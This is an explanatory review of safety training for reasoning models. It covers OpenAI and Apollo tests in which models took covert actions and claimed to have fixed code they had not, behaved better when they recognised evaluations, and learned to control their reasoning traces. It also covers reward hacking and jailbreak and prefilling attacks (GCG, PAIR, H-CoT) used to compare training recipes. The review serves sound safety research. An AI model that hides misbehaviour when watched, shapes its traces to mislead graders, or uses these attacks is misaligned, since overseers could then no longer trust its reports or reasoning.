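The test set contained 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. OpenAI and Apollo had different researchers build these with different methods so that they would be unlike the training tasks. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Rare but serious failures remained.

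The improvement was smaller in conversations that resemble real use of ChatGPT, where a model might, for example, claim to have fixed a user's code when it had not. Deception there fell by a little more than half, from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warns that the two sets of results aren't directly comparable because it measured them differently, and says it does not fully understand why the second reduction was smaller.

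One possible reason is that the models recognised the tests. After the training, they more often reasoned that someone was evaluating them. Covert actions became more common when the researchers edited such reasoning out of a trace and let the model continue, and rarer when they added it. Part of the 97% reduction may therefore come from models behaving better when they think they are being tested, which would not carry over to ordinary use. OpenAI doesn't estimate how large that part is. Reinforcement learning for general capabilities also made the models more aware of tests, so the problem isn't specific to deliberative alignment.

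The study also gives a practical reason for not showing traces to graders. When researchers see fewer covert actions, the model may have become more honest or just better at hiding them, and its behavior looks the same either way. The researchers tried to tell the two apart by reading the traces, which works only if training hasn't taught the model to make its traces look good.

### Test awareness in newer models

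Models have since become more likely to recognise tests. Apollo examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026, and OpenAI published the findings in the model's system card. In 41.1% of samples, Astra mentioned in its reasoning trace that it was being evaluated, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same high reasoning setting. At Astra's maximum setting, the figure was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, given this awareness and the short time Apollo had for testing.

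One way around the problem is to make the test look like ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Astra and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new one. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's. Astra showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol in 2.8%, both far below the rates in Apollo's tests. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

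That makes it less likely that test awareness explains Astra's better results, but the check would miss a model that recognised a test without mentioning it in its trace. The comparison also reflects everything else that changed between the two models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of deliberative alignment. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator thezvi quotes OpenAI's system card for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, as reporting still more signs of evaluation awareness.

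### What remains of the method in 2026

OpenAI continued to use the approach after the o-series paper. In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, which announces a model for classifying content under a written policy, OpenAI states that its main reasoning models learn the company's safety policies directly, and calls this deliberative alignment.

OpenAI's recent system cards give less detail about training than the 2024 paper did. The training section of the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that reasoning allows the models to follow specific guidelines and policies, and the corresponding section for GPT-6 Astra repeats this. Neither section names deliberative alignment or describes its stages, so outsiders can't tell how much of the original pipeline OpenAI still uses.

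The Astra card describes some additions. OpenAI teaches the model to apply the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, by working through many varied examples. It also uses attacker models to generate jailbreaks for safety training. To check that the resulting robustness is general, OpenAI takes half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker that it did not use for training. Astra refused at high rates on these tests. But the GPT-6.2 card, as thezvi quotes it, reports that jailbreak resistance got worse during development and that OpenAI adjusted the models' refusal boundaries in response.

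OpenAI also appears to have kept graders away from Astra's traces, since it is "fairly confident" that grading put no significant direct pressure on them. Even so, Astra's traces reveal less about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models, and during reinforcement learning Astra became better at controlling what it writes in them. OpenAI is still investigating the cause, but leaving the traces ungraded was not enough to keep them as informative as before.

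A newer experiment tested the effect of adding safety-related data to the reinforcement learning stage, which the comparison between o1-preview and o1 did not. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, OpenAI mixed a small amount of data on traits such as truthfulness and concern for human well-being into its usual reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, which covered deception, reward hacking, health conversations and other areas. Training on health conversations alone also improved results outside health. The experiment didn't test whether imitating good responses to the same conversations would have worked as well.

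## Do open recipes show that reinforcement learning beats imitation?

Reinforcement learning mostly beats imitation in the small models that researchers have tested. Three open comparisons found that it produced safer answers than imitating examples, and the two that measured over-refusal found less of it. But the advantage ranges from slight to large, and the larger gains were over imitation baselines with some clear disadvantages.

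### The TARS recipe

Kim and colleagues built TARS on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model that answers without a reasoning trace, so the light SFT stage has to teach it to write one. This stage makes three passes over the roughly 3,600 DeepSeek-R1 examples at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ (the learning rate controls how far each update moves the model's parameters). The trained model rambles and isn't especially safe. When asked what interest rate would maximise a payday lender's profits without breaking the law, it wrote a long, repetitive trace that ended with a rate slightly above the legal maximum.

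Reinforcement learning then uses 2,000 prompts and no example responses. The harmful prompts come from two public datasets and from attacks on the SFT model. The team generated the attacks with rainbow teaming, in which an attacker model writes prompts for a grid of 10 risks, such as fraud, and 12 styles, such as slang or role play. The attacker model keeps rewriting the prompts to make them more effective. Each 1,000-step run yields 120 prompts, and the team repeated the runs until it had 800.

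The training data includes harmless prompts because a model trained only on harmful ones learned to refuse almost everything. Half of the harmless prompts are ordinary instructions, and the other half are ambiguous requests from OR-Bench, such as one for a tutorial on making a clearly fictional parody account of a public figure.

Each type of prompt has its own reward:

r_s = 1 if m < 0.1, otherwise 1 − m

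r_n = σ(GRM(x, y))

r_total = r_f · r_s for harmful prompts, and r_f · r_n for harmless ones

Here m is the moderation classifier's highest harm score for the answer, and GRM(x, y) is the general reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts a score of 2 to 0.88. The format reward r_f is 1 if the response has both trace markers in the right order and 0 otherwise. Because r_f multiplies the other reward, even a safe answer gets a reward of 0 if the markers are missing.

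Ambiguous prompts count as harmless, so the model gets more reward for helping than for refusing. Adding them reduced refusals without making the model less safe. Scoring harmful prompts with the general reward model gave a similar balance between safety and helpfulness, but separate rewards let developers choose from a wider range of balances.

### A comparison with matched compute

Kim and colleagues compared TARS with three other methods, using the same prompts and about the same training compute:

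- SFT imitates eight DeepSeek-R1 traces and answers for each prompt.
- DPO learns from four pairs of responses per prompt, which the team ranked with the TARS reward. The version they used also imitates the preferred response in each pair.
- Reinforcement learning without reasoning uses the TARS algorithm and rewards, but the model writes only answers, both in the first SFT stage and afterwards.

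TARS makes three passes over 2,000 prompts with 8 rollouts each, for a total of 48,000 rollouts. The SFT baseline makes three passes over 16,000 fixed examples. Both methods therefore train on the same number of responses, but TARS generates new ones on each pass.

The team used each method to train models on five prompt mixtures that were 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% harmful prompts. A larger share of harmful prompts tends to make a model both safer and more likely to refuse harmless requests. Testing several mixtures shows whether a method improves this trade-off or only gains on one measure by losing on the other.

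The team measured safety by attacking each model with 400 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, using four attack methods, and counting how often it resisted. GCG and AutoDAN use access to the model's internals to optimise a jailbreak. PAIR uses an attacker model that keeps revising its request after reading the target's answers, and PAP uses persuasive arguments. The team measured over-refusal with the harmless prompts in XSTest.

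TARS had the best trade-off. Reinforcement learning without reasoning beat SFT with reasoning, so reward-based training contributed more than the reasoning traces, but the two worked best together. Changing the share of harmful prompts had little effect on the SFT and DPO models. The TARS models also had a better trade-off than Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They also beat an 8-billion-parameter model with circuit breakers, which disrupt the internal representations behind harmful output.

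Reinforcement learning without reasoning was safer than SFT with reasoning under PAIR but less safe under GCG, a reversal hidden by the average over four attacks. The way the team ran GCG probably explains this. GCG searches for a string of tokens that makes the model begin with a phrase such as "Sure, here is how to". The team aimed it at the start of the reasoning trace, because aiming it at the final answer would have meant searching through a trace that can exceed 1,000 tokens.

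Under this attack, a reasoning model sometimes wrote a harmful answer in place of its reasoning, then closed the trace and wrote a safe answer. The evaluation scored only the text after the closing marker, so it counted this as a successful defence. A model without a trace is scored on its first answer, so PAIR, which works on the final answer, is the fairer test of these two methods.

In Kim and colleagues' tests of TARS and SFT models trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, nearly all responses under PAIR had a complete trace. Among these, TARS resisted 94% of attacks and SFT resisted 73%. Under GCG, the rates for responses with a complete trace were 93% and 83%. GCG disrupted the format of TARS's responses more often, and only 69% had a closing marker, compared with 92% for SFT. Even when the marker was missing, TARS was somewhat safer than SFT.

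The team also found signs that TARS adjusts its reasoning to the request. Its traces averaged 290 tokens for requests to write hate speech and 457 for requests for advice that calls for a qualified professional. Its answers grew even more, from 165 to 609 tokens, so the longer traces may partly reflect questions that need longer answers.

Another test compared the models' internal representations of GCG attacks and harmless XSTest prompts. TARS separated the two groups most clearly, and did so before it wrote any reasoning. This is weaker evidence that TARS recognises harm, because the strange strings of tokens in GCG prompts could also explain the separation.

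### Why heavier imitation left less to gain

More SFT before reinforcement learning made the final TARS model worse. Kim and colleagues tried six passes of SFT at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴ instead of three at 3 × 10⁻⁵. The resulting model reasoned confidently about safety, but reinforcement learning then produced a narrower range of trade-offs between safety and helpfulness.

Heavy imitation makes rollouts more alike, so GRPO more often gives every rollout in a group the same reward, and the model learns nothing from that group. With rewards of 0 or 1, this happens to about 17% of groups of 8 if the model succeeds 80% of the time, and to 85% if it succeeds 98% of the time. The safety reward in TARS makes ties likely because every answer with a harm score below 0.1 earns exactly 1. Kim and colleagues found that the extra variety from light SFT helped mainly on harmless prompts, where the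 model could explore different ways of being helpful.

Research outside safety also suggests that a little imitation is enough. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) studied a 1-billion-parameter model and concluded that minimal SFT can teach the form of a reasoned response, while reinforcement learning improves the reasoning. DeepSeek skipped SFT for R1-Zero because it suspected that human-defined reasoning patterns would limit what the model explored.

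### *Beyond SFT* and a stronger baseline

*Beyond SFT* tested imitation more fairly. One of its SFT baselines was trained on STAR-1, the set of 1,000 safety traces, with STAR-1's recommended training settings. The reinforcement learning runs used STAR-1's prompts but not its traces. The model wrote its own responses, and Skywork, a general-purpose reward model, scored each trace and answer together. The algorithm, REINFORCE++, omits PPO's second network, as GRPO does.

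The paper measured safety with two benchmarks. AttaQ contains adversarial questions in seven categories of harm, and another reward model scores the responses. AIR-Bench covers 314 specific risks, and GPT-4o judges how often the model refuses. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

| Training | DeepSeek-derived 7B, AttaQ | DeepSeek-derived 7B, AIR-Bench | Qwen3-8B, AttaQ | Qwen3-8B, AIR-Bench |
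|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Preference optimisation on R2D-R1 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

Reinforcement learning had the highest safety score in every column. Its lead over SFT on STAR-1 was only 0.02 to 0.03 on AttaQ, and 0.07 on AIR-Bench for both models. The choice of SFT data mattered much more. For the 7B model, SFT on STAR-1 scored 0.39 higher on AttaQ than SFT on SafeChain. A developer therefore has much more to gain from reinforcement learning if their SFT data is poor.

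Reinforcement learning also depended less on a match between teacher and student. SFT on STAR-1 raised the AttaQ score of the DeepSeek-derived 7B model by 0.39, but raised that of Granite 4.0 Tiny Preview, an IBM model with a different architecture, by only 0.02. Granite started with a higher score and so had less room to improve, but the 7B model still ended up safer. Reinforcement learning did better than SFT on Granite in most AttaQ categories.

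These results don't show whether reinforcement learning improved the models' judgement about when to refuse. AIR-Bench rewards refusals, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score, and the paper didn't test for over-refusal. It also didn't use targeted jailbreak attacks like those in the TARS comparison.

### Entropy at reflection words

*Beyond SFT* also looked for a reason why reinforcement learning helps. It examined words such as "wait", "hmm", "but" and "alternatively", which often mark a point where a trace may change direction. At each one, it calculated the entropy of the model's next-token distribution:

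H = −Σ p_j log p_j

Here p_j is the probability of token j. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token, and one bit when two tokens are equally likely. To compare the models on the same text, the paper measured each version's entropy at the reflection words in passages the original 7B model had written.

| Model | AttaQ (unsafe prompts) | AIME 2024 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.24 | 3.12 |
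| After SFT | 0.12 | 2.73 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.09 | 3.00 |

In the paper's interpretation, reinforcement learning makes the model more decisive about unsafe prompts, so it explores fewer harmful directions, but still lets it explore in mathematics. SFT reduced exploration on both kinds of prompt.

The evidence for this is thin. SFT alone accounts for most of the drop on unsafe prompts. Low entropy also shows only that a model's output is predictable, whether it complies or refuses. In mathematics, the paper links the lower entropy after SFT to weaker reasoning, but SFT on STAR-1 slightly raised the model's accuracy on these AIME problems.

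### AlphaAlign's reward for correct refusals

TARS and *Beyond SFT* both need a learned grader for safety. *AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) replaces the grader with a simple rule. Each training prompt is labeled harmful or benign, and a program checks whether the answer contains a known refusal phrase such as "Sorry, I can't comply". The model also receives an instruction to reason about safety before it answers, but no example traces.

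The reward is:

R = r_f · V_f + r_a · V_r for harmful prompts

R = r_f · V_f − r_a · V_r + R_h for benign prompts

V_f is 1 if the response has the required format, V_r is 1 if the answer is a refusal, and r_f and r_a set how much each counts. R_h is a bonus for helpful answers to benign prompts. A reward model scores a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer that scores above the group's average gets a bonus that grows with the gap. Answers below the average get no bonus and no penalty, so a mediocre answer to a benign question still scores better than a refusal.

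The team trained three instruction-tuned models with PPO in fewer than 200 steps. They compared AlphaAlign with training on generic refusals, with circuit breakers, and with SCoT, which teaches a model to reason about safety from example traces. The table gives the percentage of jailbreaks that succeeded on the WildGuardTest benchmark and the percentage of harmless requests in the CoCoNot benchmark that the model handled correctly.

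| Method | Qwen 3B, jailbreaks | Qwen 3B, harmless | Llama 3B, jailbreaks | Llama 3B, harmless | Qwen 7B, jailbreaks | Qwen 7B, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6 | 88.9 | 14.0 | 88.9 | 27.1 | 96.3 |
| Generic refusals | 18.5 | 86.5 | 3.8 | 84.4 | 3.6 | 87.3 |
| Circuit breakers | 14.0 | 87.3 | 5.5 | 93.1 | 0.9 | 98.9 |
| SCoT | 9.4 | 74.9 | 11.3 | 76.8 | 2.5 | 89.4 |
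| AlphaAlign | 6.4 | 91.3 | 2.4 | 91.3 | 0.3 | 93.1 |

AlphaAlign resisted jailbreaks best on all three models. It also correctly handled 4 to 16 percentage points more of the harmless requests than SCoT, the imitation method closest to it. Circuit breakers caused fewer needless refusals than AlphaAlign on the Llama model and the larger Qwen model, but on that Qwen model they let through 5.8% of the plainly worded harmful requests in StrongREJECT, while AlphaAlign blocked them all.

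In another experiment, the team trained a version of Qwen2.5-3B that had no instruction tuning, using only the safety reward. The model became safer than Alibaba's instruction-tuned version, and its over-refusal rate fell during training. This suggests that the model had already learned a lot in pretraining about which requests are harmful, and that rewards could bring this out without any examples.

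If the model safely redirects a harmful request instead of refusing it, AlphaAlign's program finds no refusal phrase and gives the same reward as it would for harmful instructions. AlphaAlign therefore can't teach the model the kind of redirection that TARS's moderation classifier allows. The prompt labels also have to be right, because a mislabelled prompt rewards the wrong behaviour every time.

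### Safety training in released models

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1, a model whose weights anyone can download. The final stage uses reinforcement learning to improve helpfulness and harmlessness as well as reasoning. Each general prompt belongs to either a helpfulness set or a safety set, and the set determines which reward model scores the response.

The helpfulness model scores only the final answer, to reduce interference with the reasoning. The harmlessness model, which DeepSeek trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, evaluates the trace as well. In OpenAI's reinforcement learning for o1, by contrast, the judge had no access to the trace.

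The final stage lasted 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used the general prompts and their reward models only in the last 400. It found that longer training against these reward models could lead to reward hacking.

DeepSeek later published a version of the paper in *Nature*, titled *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the company added details about its training data and the model's safety in response to peer reviewers. The supplement reports safety tests and 12,000 questions about harmlessness in the reinforcement learning data.

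R1 gave unsafe responses to 25.2% of DeepSeek's 1,120 in-house safety questions, compared with 17.6% for DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model built from the same pretrained base. On HarmBench, R1's safety score was 58% when the evaluation covered only the answer and 35% when it also covered the trace. V3 scored 67%. DeepSeek attributes R1's weak HarmBench result largely to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics. Still, the gap between 58% and 35% shows that including traces in the safety reward didn't make them as safe as the answers.

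DeepSeek's own service adds a filter outside the model. It checks conversations for risky keywords, sends flagged ones to V3 for review and can retract a response. With this filter, R1's unsafe rate on the in-house questions fell from 25.2% to 8.5%, while its rejection rate rose from 5.6% to 27.3%. DeepSeek recommends that other developers add a similar filter.

We can't tell from R1's results how much its safety training helped, because DeepSeek doesn't report results for a version without it. The results do show that a safety stage doesn't guarantee a safe model, especially when it is a small part of training that mostly rewards reasoning.

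Other released models show a different pattern. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, gave 1,000 harmful prompts to two small Qwen3 models, OLMo 3 7B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Most traces stayed harmless, but when one became harmful, the answer usually became less safe too. These models had different kinds of training, so the test can't show whether reinforcement learning caused the safe traces or the failures.

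### How fair were the imitation baselines?

The TARS comparison depends heavily on how well the team tuned SFT. Its main SFT baseline used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, ten times the rate in the light SFT stage. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that lower rates help models generalise instead of memorising, and they found that the SFT baseline overfitted to its training prompts. *Beyond SFT* used a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ for its SFT baselines, 60 times lower, although its models and batch sizes also differed.

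The TARS paper reports attempts to improve SFT. One sampled 16 DeepSeek-R1 responses per prompt and kept the best 8 according to the TARS reward. Another used different harmful prompts and twice as many training passes. Neither made the model much safer, and the paper concludes that the learning rate mattered more than the examples or the amount of compute. But these attempts used rates of 1 × 10⁻⁴ and 3 × 10⁻⁴, both well above the rate that had worked in the light SFT stage, so SFT might have done considerably better at a lower one.

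Another weakness is that the SFT baseline in TARS imitated DeepSeek-R1, which often responds unsafely, while TARS learned from a moderation classifier designed to detect harm. Part of TARS's advantage could therefore come from better supervision rather than from training on fresh rollouts. Choosing the best 8 of 16 responses reduces this problem, but the responses still come from a much larger model whose reasoning may not suit a 1.5-billion-parameter student.

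*Beyond SFT* is more convincing on tuning, and it found a much smaller advantage for reinforcement learning over the best SFT data. But it has a similar problem with supervision, because the Skywork reward model guided only the reinforcement learning runs. A different reward model scored the AttaQ responses, but if both give higher scores to the same style, training against the first could raise scores on the second without an equal gain in safety.

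All three comparisons used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the advantage holds for the largest models. Kim and Kumar tested a 7B version of TARS, but mainly as a baseline for their method, SEAR, which gives the trace and the answer separate rewards. Their 1.5B SEAR model performed about as well as the 7B TARS model. At this scale, a better reward can apparently improve performance as much as using a much larger model.

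The comparisons also focus on final answers. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports that PPO and GRPO made the answers safe but not the reasoning traces, so better answer scores don't establish that the traces improved.

The most important missing baseline is SFT on the model's own filtered responses, as in ThinkSafe. *STAR-S* (2026) describes an iterative version that refreshes the data without reinforcement learning. In each round, developers fine-tune the original model on the responses that passed a moderation filter, then use the fine-tuned model to write the next round of data. TARS and *Beyond SFT* included neither version, so their results can't separate the benefit of reinforcement learning from the benefit of training a model on its own best responses.

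## Does rewarding safe answers also make the reasoning safe?

In most published tests, rewarding safe answers also made the reasoning traces safer, but the traces improved less than the answers did. The gap was widest when someone had tampered with the start of the trace. Grading the trace as well narrows the gap but reduces the number of safe answers. Grading traces is also controversial, because a graded trace may become worse evidence of what a model is doing.

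### How traces and answers disagree

A model can plan harm in its trace and then refuse, or recognise harm in its trace and then comply. In *Beyond Safe Answers*, Yun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) measured how often each happens in the DeepSeek-derived Qwen 7B model. They gave it the harmful prompts from StrongREJECT and had GPT-4o grade the trace and the answer separately. Both were unsafe in 52.1% of responses and both were safe in 21.4%. In another 25.2% the trace was unsafe but the answer was safe, and in only 1.3% the reverse was true. More than half of the safe answers therefore followed an unsafe trace.

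Recognising harm and then complying is worse for the public, because the harmful answer reaches the user. *Safety Context Injection* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) connects this failure with requests whose purpose is hidden behind an educational, fictional or multi-step story. How common the failure appears depends on what counts as safe reasoning. In the self-jailbreaking cases that Yong and Bach studied, the trace usually contained a statement that the request was harmful, followed by an excuse to help. Such a trace would pass a judge that checks only whether the model recognised the harm, but fail one that also checks what the model concluded.

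If a model plans harm in its reasoning trace and then refuses, anyone who can read the trace still gets any instructions it contains. Anyone who runs an open model can see its traces, and other AI agents may use them as input. The refusal may also be fragile, since the model has to switch from planning harm to refusing at the last moment, and an attacker may be able to prevent that switch.

On the other hand, a trace may discuss harm for a good reason. To decide whether a chemistry question is dangerous, a model may have to consider what someone could do with the answer. If the trace stays private and the model reliably refuses, such reasoning does little damage.

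Graders differ in what they count as unsafe reasoning. The grading prompt in *SAVeR²* penalises a trace for even speculating about specific materials, steps or techniques for causing harm. SARA's metric accepts a trace that plans the harm at length, as long as one sentence identifies the problem and turns towards refusal.

Automatic judges are also less reliable on traces than on answers. Yun and colleagues had five people label 100 responses and compared six safety evaluators with those labels. All six were 5 to 24 percentage points less accurate on traces. GPT-4o was the most accurate, at 90% on answers and 85% on traces.

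### Measuring the mismatch

*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, the September 2026 paper that introduced SARA, measures the disagreement with a metric called the Deceptive Safety Alignment Rate (DSAR). For each response to a harmful prompt:

r = 1 if the trace contains a safety-aware sentence or is safe as a whole, otherwise 0

s = 1 if the answer is safe, otherwise 0

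DSAR = the share of responses in which r ≠ s

A sentence counts as safety-aware only if it identifies the request as harmful and, for that reason, refuses, stops or redirects. Mentioning the danger and then carrying on doesn't count. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20B judges each sentence separately, and the guard classifier Qwen3Guard judges the whole trace and the answer.

The alternative test for r covers traces that stay harmless without identifying the request as harmful. In one example, a user wants to tell people of other races, ages and genders not to talk to him, and the trace shifts towards inclusive ways of dealing with other people.

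Despite its name, DSAR detects only disagreement between two classifiers' verdicts, not an intention to deceive. A model whose traces and answers were all unsafe would get a perfect score of zero, so DSAR has to be read alongside the safety scores.

The paper tested five models on the 313 StrongREJECT prompts and 500 harmful prompts from the SafeChain dataset. Each model answered once normally and once with a prefilled trace, which began with a fixed statement of intent to comply and then 100 tokens from a weak 1.5B model. In the table, arrows run from the normal result to the prefilled one, and all figures are percentages. "DS" marks models that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's traces.

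| Model | Prompts | Safety-aware traces | Safe answers | DSAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-8B | StrongREJECT | 89.1 → 52.1 | 99.4 → 97.4 | 5.8 → 37.4 |
| Gemma4-8B | SafeChain | 63.6 → 29.0 | 72.4 → 65.6 | 20.8 → 31.2 |
| DS-Llama3-8B | StrongREJECT | 49.8 → 39.3 | 53.0 → 50.2 | 23.6 → 28.8 |
| DS-Llama3-8B | SafeChain | 26.2 → 11.6 | 57.2 → 56.8 | 22.4 → 26.2 |
| DS-Qwen3-8B | StrongREJECT | 90.7 → 53.4 | 99.4 → 87.9 | 2.6 → 33.2 |
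| DS-Qwen3-8B | SafeChain | 56.6 → 22.2 | 79.8 → 61.2 | 15.0 → 34.4 |
| DS-Qwen2-14B | StrongREJECT | 65.8 → 32.9 | 61.0 → 53.7 | 26.2 → 25.6 |
| DS-Qwen2-14B | SafeChain | 33.8 → 13.4 | 64.0 → 59.8 | 20.2 → 22.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | StrongREJECT | 99.0 → 97.8 | 100.0 → 98.7 | 0.0 → 1.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | SafeChain | 83.2 → 77.6 | 91.0 → 83.4 | 5.8 → 10.8 |

Prefilling increased the mismatch in nine of the ten comparisons. Except in GPT-OSS-20B, it reduced safety-aware traces much more than safe answers. The clearest case is Gemma4-8B, whose safety-aware traces fell by 37 points on StrongREJECT while its answers stayed almost as safe. DSAR fell only for DS-Qwen2-14B on StrongREJECT, but this was not an improvement because both its traces and its answers got worse.

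The paper's human check only partly supports the metric. Three people labelled 100 normal responses from DS-Qwen2-14B, and the automatic pipeline agreed with their majority verdict on 92. It found 13 unsafe traces with safe answers and 5 safe traces with unsafe answers. But the sample contained no prefilled traces, where the mismatches were largest.

The paper attributes the mismatch to rewards that cover only the answer. As evidence, it compares the models' internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts just before the trace and just before the answer. In a two-dimensional projection, the centres of the two groups were 8 to 19 units apart before the trace and 50 to 64 before the answer. But the DeepSeek-derived models learned to reason by imitation, so answer-only rewards can't have shaped them directly. GPT-OSS-20B also shows the same difference in its representations but almost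 no mismatch in its behaviour. A training experiment is better evidence of whether answer-only rewards cause the mismatch.

### What an answer-only reward does to the trace

The team trained versions of two of the models with a reward for safe answers alone, and other versions with SARA's reward, which also covers the trace. They trained each version with and without bad openings inserted into half of the training examples, a technique they took from RECAP. In this table, the prefilled results come from StrongREJECT and the normal ones from SafeChain.

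| Model and reward | Prefilled, safety-aware traces | Prefilled, safe answers | Normal, safety-aware traces | Normal, safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DS-Qwen3-8B**, no safety training | 53.4 | 87.9 | 56.6 | 79.8 |
| Answer only | 51.8 | 99.8 | 75.2 | 99.2 |
| Answer only, bad openings (RECAP) | 57.8 | 99.4 | 71.0 | 98.8 |
| Trace and answer | 62.9 | 92.1 | 89.0 | 97.8 |
| Trace and answer, bad openings (SARA) | 75.1 | 97.4 | 72.8 | 95.4 |
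| **DS-Qwen2-14B**, no safety training | 32.9 | 53.7 | 33.8 | 64.0 |
| Answer only | 53.7 | 92.7 | 81.6 | 96.6 |
| Answer only, bad openings (RECAP) | 70.9 | 99.0 | 75.8 | 96.6 |
| Trace and answer | 76.4 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 95.2 |
| Trace and answer, bad openings (SARA) | 77.0 | 95.9 | 80.4 | 95.0 |

Rewarding answers clearly changed the traces on normal prompts. The share of safety-aware traces rose by 19 points in the 8B model and by 48 in the 14B model, even though the graders never read the traces. This is what we would expect from GRPO's design wherever safe answers usually follow safety-aware traces.

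With prefilling, rewarding safe answers no longer makes the reasoning safer. In the 8B model, the plain answer reward raised safe answers to 99.8% but did not increase the share of safety-aware traces. The model had learned to give a safe answer after an unsafe trace. RECAP's bad openings should help in this situation, but with them only 57.8% of the 8B model's traces were safety-aware, while 99.4% of its answers were safe. The 14B model reached 70.9% safety-aware traces.

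The 42.2% of traces outside that 57.8% include some that were harmless but had no explicit safety-aware sentence. This version's DSAR was 29.1% and nearly all of its answers were safe, so roughly 29% of its responses combined an unsafe trace with a safe answer. For SARA, that share is at most 14.7%.

### SARA's reward for the trace

For a harmful prompt, SARA's reward is:

R = ½ · R_cot · R_SA + ½ · R_ans

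R_SA = 1 − k/N

IBM's Granite Guardian, a guard model, scores the trace (R_cot) and the answer (R_ans) from 0 to 1. N is the number of sentences in the trace, and k is the position of the first safety-aware sentence, counting from zero. If the trace has no such sentence, R_SA is zero.

Suppose a trace has 20 sentences and the model first recognises the danger at k = 5, so R_SA is 0.75. If the guard gives the trace 0.8 and the answer 0.9, the total reward is ½ × 0.8 × 0.75 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.75. Without the safety-aware sentence, the same response would receive 0.45. For benign prompts, the trace gets no reward, and a judge scores only how far the answer avoids an unnecessary refusal.

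The formula rewards early recognition because the team wants the model to notice harm before it plans anything. This also discourages the model from weighing an ambiguous request before reaching a verdict. Because the formula divides k by N, a model can raise its reward by writing more after it recognizes the harm. Recognizing harm at k = 5 earns 0.75 in a 20-sentence trace and 0.9 in a 50-sentence trace.

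An ablation on DS-Qwen3-8B separates the parts of the reward, all with bad openings in the training data.

| Reward | Prefilled, safety-aware traces | Prefilled, safe answers | Prefilled, DSAR | Normal, safety-aware traces | Normal, safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer (R_ans) | 57.8 | 99.4 | 29.1 | 71.0 | 98.8 |
| Whole trace (R_cot) | 64.2 | 99.4 | 15.6 | 65.4 | 97.4 |
| Early recognition (R_SA) | 71.6 | 93.3 | 18.5 | 71.4 | 87.4 |
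| Full SARA reward | 75.1 | 97.4 | 14.7 | 72.8 | 95.4 |

Rewarding the whole trace produced as many safe answers under prefilling as rewarding the answer, and about half the mismatch. Grading reasoning can therefore change a model's behavior as well as the text of its reasoning. More worryingly, rewarding early recognition led to about as many safety-aware traces on normal prompts as rewarding the answer, but only 87.4% of the answers were safe, compared with 98.8%. Some of the safety-aware sentences evidently had little effect on the answer.

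Adding SARA's trace reward lowered the share of safe answers in all eight comparisons with an answer-only reward, by 1.4 to 7.7 percentage points. Some of these drops reflect a small number of responses. Under prefilling, the 8B model's share fell from 99.4% to 97.4%, which means 8 unsafe answers out of 313 instead of 2. On normal prompts, the same model gave 23 unsafe answers out of 500 instead of 6. A developer who cares only about the answers users receive would choose the answer-only reward.

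The gain in trace safety should also be read with some caution, because the model that judges sentences for SARA's reward also produces the main figure for safety-aware traces. A model could learn to score well with that particular judge. The team therefore rescored the traces with two other models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen2.5-32B. Under prefilling, SARA led RECAP by 15.3 and 18.2 points with these judges, compared with 17.3 with the original. On normal prompts, SARA and RECAP differed little, and which one was ahead depended on the judge.

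This makes it unlikely that the gain depends on one judge's quirks. But all three judges check for the same kind of sentence, so the result doesn't show whether the rewarded sentence affects the answer. A direct test would be to remove the sentence, let the model continue, and see whether the answer changes.

The results give little evidence that safer traces make a model harder to attack in general. On H-CoT, an attack that hijacks a model's safety reasoning and was not used in training, the 8B model answered safely 52% of the time with SARA and 50% with RECAP. The 14B model scored 56% with both. SARA and RECAP were also close on an attack that puts 16 harmful examples in the prompt.

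### SAVeR² and finer rewards

*SAVeR²*, from November 2026, divides the reward for a harmful prompt into four parts:

R = R_reasoning + R_harmless + R_consistent + R_useful

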